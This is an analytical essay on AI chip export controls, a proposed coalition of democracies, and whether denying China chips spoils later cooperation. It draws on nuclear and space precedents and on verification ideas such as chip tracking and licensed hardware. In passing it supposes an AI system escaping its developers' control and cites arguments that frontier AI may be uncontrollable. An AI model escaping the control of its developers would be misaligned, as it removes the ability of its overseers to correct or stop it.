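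Nearly all of these machines also use Nvidia's chips. A joint project could let its members stop relying on American and Chinese models, but they would still depend just as much on American permission to buy hardware. Abecassis and colleagues accept this for now and suggest concentrating on models first.

That dependence is the best evidence for the view that most countries will stay with the coalition whatever they think of its motives. Huawei's entire 2026 output, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, would provide only half the computing power of the UAE's proposed yearly quota if the UAE filled it with Nvidia's B300s, and Chinese companies want several times that output. DeepSeek's failed training run on Ascend chips won't have encouraged foreign buyers either. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries.

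On chips, this argument is convincing for the next few years. A country that resents the controls still obeys them as long as China has nothing comparable to sell. The argument may weaken first for running finished models. Winter-Levy points out that this can need fewer of the best chips than training does, and Huawei's output compares somewhat better with Nvidia's for this work. Huawei probably won't have many chips to spare before the early 2030s, when China might become self-sufficient. Until then the coalition can count on these countries to buy its chips, but not to help it. Malaysia, for example, will tell its data centres to apply for licences, but it has also told Washington that Chinese chipmakers are welcome.

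## Whether denial spoils a later offer of cooperation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join the coalition, including countries it now refuses to supply. For that to happen, China would have to accept an invitation from governments that had spent years holding it back. By then, it might not need their chips or believe their promises.

### The case for refusing first

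A coalition can reward China only with something China can't already get. If Nvidia sold its best chips to everyone, no government would open its data centres to foreign inspectors in return for them.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement follows this logic. An international agency would set safety rules for AI, and members would sell large numbers of state-of-the-art chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. Members could reconsider a refusal once a country complied. Belfield concedes that China might see the agreement as hostile, but replies that the 2024 controls cut China off regardless of what it did, while the agreement would give it a way to regain access.

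Access to chips would remain a valuable reward after the first delivery, because stockpiled chips soon fall behind newer ones. At the pace of recent years, Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as its best chip from four years earlier. A country that bought a large stock and then broke its promises would soon need more chips, and coalition members could refuse to sell them.

Exclusion also protects the members' own rules. If members require developers to test dangerous models before release, developers have a reason to move to a non-member country that doesn't require the tests but can buy the same chips. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and doubts that members would want to supply it.

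Supporters also hope to gain time to write the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, began work in 1957 and settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. AI has no such agency yet, and a lead of five to 11 months over Chinese models is very short by comparison. But the coalition can keep working on the rules after Chinese models catch up, until China no longer needs foreign chips, which is unlikely before the early 2030s.

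So far denial has not stopped China from talking. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the September summit scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and promised a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. The chip controls stayed in place throughout. When Washington tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen summit, American officials prepared for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The summit still went ahead. But nobody has tested whether China would accept anything as intrusive as inspections from a government that denies it chips.

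### Why the offer might fail

Denial may convince China never to depend on the coalition again, and Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests that it already has. Defenders of denial reply, correctly, that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. But even if denial did not cause Beijing's determination to do without the coalition's chips, that determination makes an offer of chips a weak incentive to cooperate.

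A better reply is that states can cooperate without depending on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their missiles in 1972 and 1987 because each feared the other's missiles. Mutual fear could also lead to an AI agreement, but the offer of chips would then have contributed little to it.

The promise to share after winning is also doubtful, because a coalition with a decisive lead would need China's consent less than before, and every chip it handed over would shrink its advantage. The same commitment problem arose with the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once a system of international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

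Amodei's terms add to the doubt. He writes that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, but members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. China's leaders could reasonably conclude that joining would mean changing how the Communist Party governs. A coalition may have good moral reasons for that condition, but it can't impose it and also expect China to see membership as a realistic reward.

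Defenders can answer that AI would make the coalition so rich that it would give up little by sharing. This argument is more convincing for medicines than for chips, because a new cancer drug does not help China catch up.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, raises the more basic objection that a biological weapon designed with AI, or a system that escaped its developers' control, would threaten people inside and outside the coalition. Rules against such dangers need inspectors where the dangers are, which may be in countries the members don't trust. The rules also need to be legitimate, and Ryan argues that governments are unlikely to cooperate with rules they had no part in writing. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyberdefences leave many of them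 badly exposed. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, with the most exposed states helping to set the standards.

Ryan also supplies a counter-argument in the history of the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Ryan concludes that work on inspections should start early, but the history also shows that broad membership achieves little by itself. The Soviet Union was a leading sponsor of the convention, yet it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after ratifying it.

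Defenders of the coalition can add that small groups of countries often draft the first version of international rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, started with seven countries in 1975 and now has 48. But one of the seven was the Soviet Union. That supports a position between Ryan's and Amodei's, in which a few countries, including the main rival, start without waiting for everyone else.

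Tegmark's essay against the entente, *The Hopium Wars*, objects to the race itself. Tegmark thinks AI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. His reason is that developers are closer to building AI that matches people at nearly every mental task than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that when a lead lasts only months, countries that drop safety rules to get ahead accept permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

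Neither argument counts directly against refusing chips. A coalition can deny China chips and still regulate its own developers strictly, as Amodei now proposes. If the controls ended, Chinese developers would still compete with American ones, and they would have more chips. Denial could even slow the race if coalition members used their lead to go slower, but this benefit is still hypothetical because American developers have so far sped up.

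A reader commenting on Tegmark's essay observed that people tend to accept the entente if they fear a permanent dictatorship more than losing control of AI, and to reject it if they fear losing control more. Tegmark replied that even someone who thinks dictatorship is much more likely should not build a machine that nobody knows how to control.

Tegmark proposes instead that each country, out of self-interest, ban AI it can't control and make full use of AI it can. The United States and China would then harmonise their standards and jointly strong-arm everyone else into following. This would also create a club that puts pressure on outsiders, but China would help run it. The plan depends on both governments being convinced of the danger. If one thinks it can keep control, it will continue development out of self-interest, and the other will want inspectors after all.

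### Four cases of denial

Governments have refused a technology first and shared it later several times. The fourth case here is one in which the offer never came.

| Target | What others refused | What the target did | How cooperation came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nuclear weapons information, from 1946 | Tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957 | 1958: exchange of weapons information and materials |
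| Countries without nuclear weapons | Weapons technology | Mostly built no weapons | 1970: civilian technology in return for inspections and no weapons |
| India | Reactors and fuel, after 1974; later a supercomputer and rocket technology | Developed its own | 2008: civilian nuclear trade in return for inspections at civilian sites |
| China | Satellite technology, from 1999; work with NASA, from 2011 | Completed a space station in 2022 | It has not come |

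Britain helped build the first atomic bomb and expected to keep sharing the results. Congress ended that with the McMahon Act of 1946, which forbade Americans to pass nuclear secrets even to allies. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb. The programme took about 11 per cent of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952, according to UK Defence Journal. After Britain's first test, one of its nuclear engineers praised the McMahon Act.

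In 1949 the United States offered to make atomic bombs available to Britain if Britain cut back its own programme. The British refused because they thought a first-class power should not depend on others for such a weapon. The Chinese government seems to have reasoned similarly about Nvidia's H200 chips.

Britain qualified for full cooperation in 1958 because it had built nuclear weapons on its own. The amended American law let officials share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in building its own. Britain bought a complete submarine reactor, and over the next two decades it exchanged 5.4 tonnes of plutonium for American tritium and highly enriched uranium. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *the mutual defense agreement* describes an exchange that still covers weapons and submarine propulsion. Twelve years of denial evidently did no lasting damage. But unlike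 China today, Britain was an American ally with the same enemy, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had just alarmed both countries.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every country has joined, is closest to what supporters of the coalition have in mind. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate disarmament. Suppliers could export nuclear material and equipment only under the IAEA's safeguards.

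But most of these countries had no bomb to give up, and many had American or Soviet protection. The treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, including China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. China's position in AI today is more like its position then than like that of a country with no nuclear programme.

Nuclear material is also easier to inspect than AI chips. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a bomb usually takes about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. But the same AI chip can be used to design a drug or a weapon. Ansari adds that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation that border guards could detect, and that anyone with access to a finished model can copy it.

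India refused to join the treaty, and in 1974 it tested a bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, the United States later stopped supplying fuel, and India went on to build its own reactors. Denials in other fields had similar results. After the United States refused to sell it a powerful Cray supercomputer in the late 1980s, India set up a state computing centre, which produced its own machine in 1991. In 1993 the United States pressured Russia into not transferring rocket engine technology to India, which first successfully flew an engine of its own design in 2014.

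The supercomputer is the case most similar to AI chips, but the similarity is limited. India built it from processors made by a British company, so it needed only one foreign supplier willing to sell. China has no such supplier for EUV machines.

In 2008 a uranium shortage had India's reactors running at about half capacity. That September the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual rules. India opened 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors and kept its weapons. Relief was still valuable to India after 34 years of denial because it had found substitutes for foreign equipment but not for the fuel. Washington's main motive, however, was to gain a partner against China. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they would do better to wait for the politics to change than to accept the terms.

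The space case involves the same two countries as the chip controls. A law passed in October 1998 put satellites under the same export rules as weapons from March 1999, and American satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission, and China never joined the International Space Station. But China had already planned its own station in 1992, so exclusion can't have been the original reason for it. China now invites foreign astronauts to its station, and in 2025 it lent moon samples to two American universities. By contrast, the United States invited Russia, its former rival, into the space station project in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere.

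A country needs only one space station, but it needs millions of AI chips and has to replace them every few years. China will therefore find it harder to do without foreign chips than it did without NASA. That need makes a later offer of cooperation more attractive, as India's need for uranium did in 2008. Still, Britain and India waited more than a decade for cooperation, and they got it without giving up what they had built. If AI becomes decisive within a few years, the coalition can't wait that long for relations to recover.

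### Counting the chips

An agreement to limit AI depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the existing chips, install cameras so that none could leave unseen, and then record each new chip as it was made. Governments could start doing this with today's technology if they let the inspectors in.

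*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the factory matters so much because inspectors who track every new chip have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, instead of indefinitely. They can track new chips today because a handful of companies make the processors, memory and EUV machines. Any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production.

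Hidden chips are the weak point. Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies, but have located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. That many chips could train a typical 2026 Claude model in less than ten months. If algorithms improved sixfold over the next year, the same chips could do it in seven weeks.

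Denial both helps and hinders this work. It helps by keeping advanced chipmaking in a few friendly countries. As long as TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, coalition members can count those chips without asking Beijing. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls also reduce the number of governments whose consent an agreement needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists keeping the supply chain in a small group of countries as one preparation for a treaty.

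Withholding the chips themselves makes them harder to count, because smugglers, unlike open buyers, try to leave no record. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The gap between those figures is about 45 times what a typical Claude training run needs. China might not know the true number either, so even an honest declaration could look like cheating.

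Output from Chinese factories would also be hard to verify. Inspectors know where SMIC's plants are, but they need Beijing's permission to enter, and once inside they would have to work out how many working chips each wafer produces. If Huawei declared a yield of 35 per cent when the true figure was 36, about 25,000 H100-equivalents a year would go unrecorded at its expected 2026 output, nearly enough for one of those training runs.

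Ansari estimates that chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, so if work began in early 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari expects the concentration of chipmaking to last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. After that, the coalition could no longer put the counters into most of China's chips just by ordering its own manufacturers to include them.

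A coalition that cared mainly about verification would therefore withhold equipment and sell registered chips. This would keep production where members can see it and reduce the reward for smuggling, but it would also give away part of the coalition's lead. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation and very loose ones lead to more evasion, so some compromise between verification and preserving the lead is probably unavoidable.

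### Designs for an offer China could believe

The coalition could publish its entry conditions. A government would then know what it had to do, and members would find it more embarrassing to add demands later. The conditions would have to be things inspectors can check, such as a registry of chips or a test before each large model's release, rather than "shared values". Published conditions are convincing only if members also say who decides whether a country has met them, and by what date. The European Union published its membership criteria in 1993 and accepted Turkey as a candidate in 1999, but Turkey is still outside, partly because every existing member has a veto.

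Relief in stages deals with the fear that one side will take what it wants and stop. Suppose that in each stage China receives chips worth v and then makes a concession that costs it c. If it keeps the chips and refuses the concession, it saves c but gets nothing more. Keeping the deal pays as long as

c < δ × v

where δ is the weight China gives to the next stage. It combines a discount for waiting with the chance that the deal will still exist. Take a discount of 5 per cent a year and, given how often American policy changes, an even chance that the deal survives each year.

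| Length of a stage | δ | Largest concession China would make |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.48 | 48% of the value of the chips |
| Three months | 0.83 | 83% |
| One month | 0.94 | 94% |

Short stages make much larger concessions possible, but only if inspectors work equally fast. If they need a year to notice a broken promise, China can collect a year's chips before deliveries stop, and monthly stages are no better than yearly ones. The coalition could then stop further relief but could not take back the chips already in China.

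Monitored chips could solve that last problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds, including chips with a built-in limit on computation and chips that need a licence to keep working. If licences expired every few months, the coalition could withdraw relief by not renewing them. Buyers might welcome some monitoring too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that companies in countries Washington considers risky may want a way to prove that they keep to their export licences. A data centre in Malaysia is one example.

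China would probably see such a chip as giving the United States an off-switch inside China's economy. In July 2025, after members of Congress had proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. Ansari expects other importers to raise the same objection and mentions a possible answer, which is to require several governments to approve a decision jointly. China could hold one of the votes, and members could put the same hardware in their own chips. But nobody has worked out such a system in detail, and a determined state could still try to tamper with chips it holds.

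Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler restriction, which is to connect a group of, say, 128 chips with fast links but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. China could then provide AI to its citizens without gaining much ability to train frontier models. The restriction needs only small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to watch the cables. China could still run many copies of a finished model, and some of those copies could do AI research.

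The last design gives countries some of the benefits before they accept all the obligations. The IAEA is a precedent, since its members include India, Pakistan and Israel, none of which has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A coalition could likewise share medicines or the results of safety research. Outsiders would see whether the coalition keeps its word while it still has a reason to want their goodwill, which makes its promise to share later more believable.

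Early sharing can also go badly wrong, as Canada found when India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium. The safest things to share are those that don't help the recipient build stronger AI, but these are also the least likely to persuade it to accept limits on AI. Cybersecurity may be an exception, because Chinese officials already fear what models like Mythos could do to their networks. The coalition could use such a model to find flaws in widely used software and send Chinese companies the fixes at the same time as everyone else, without giving China the model itself.
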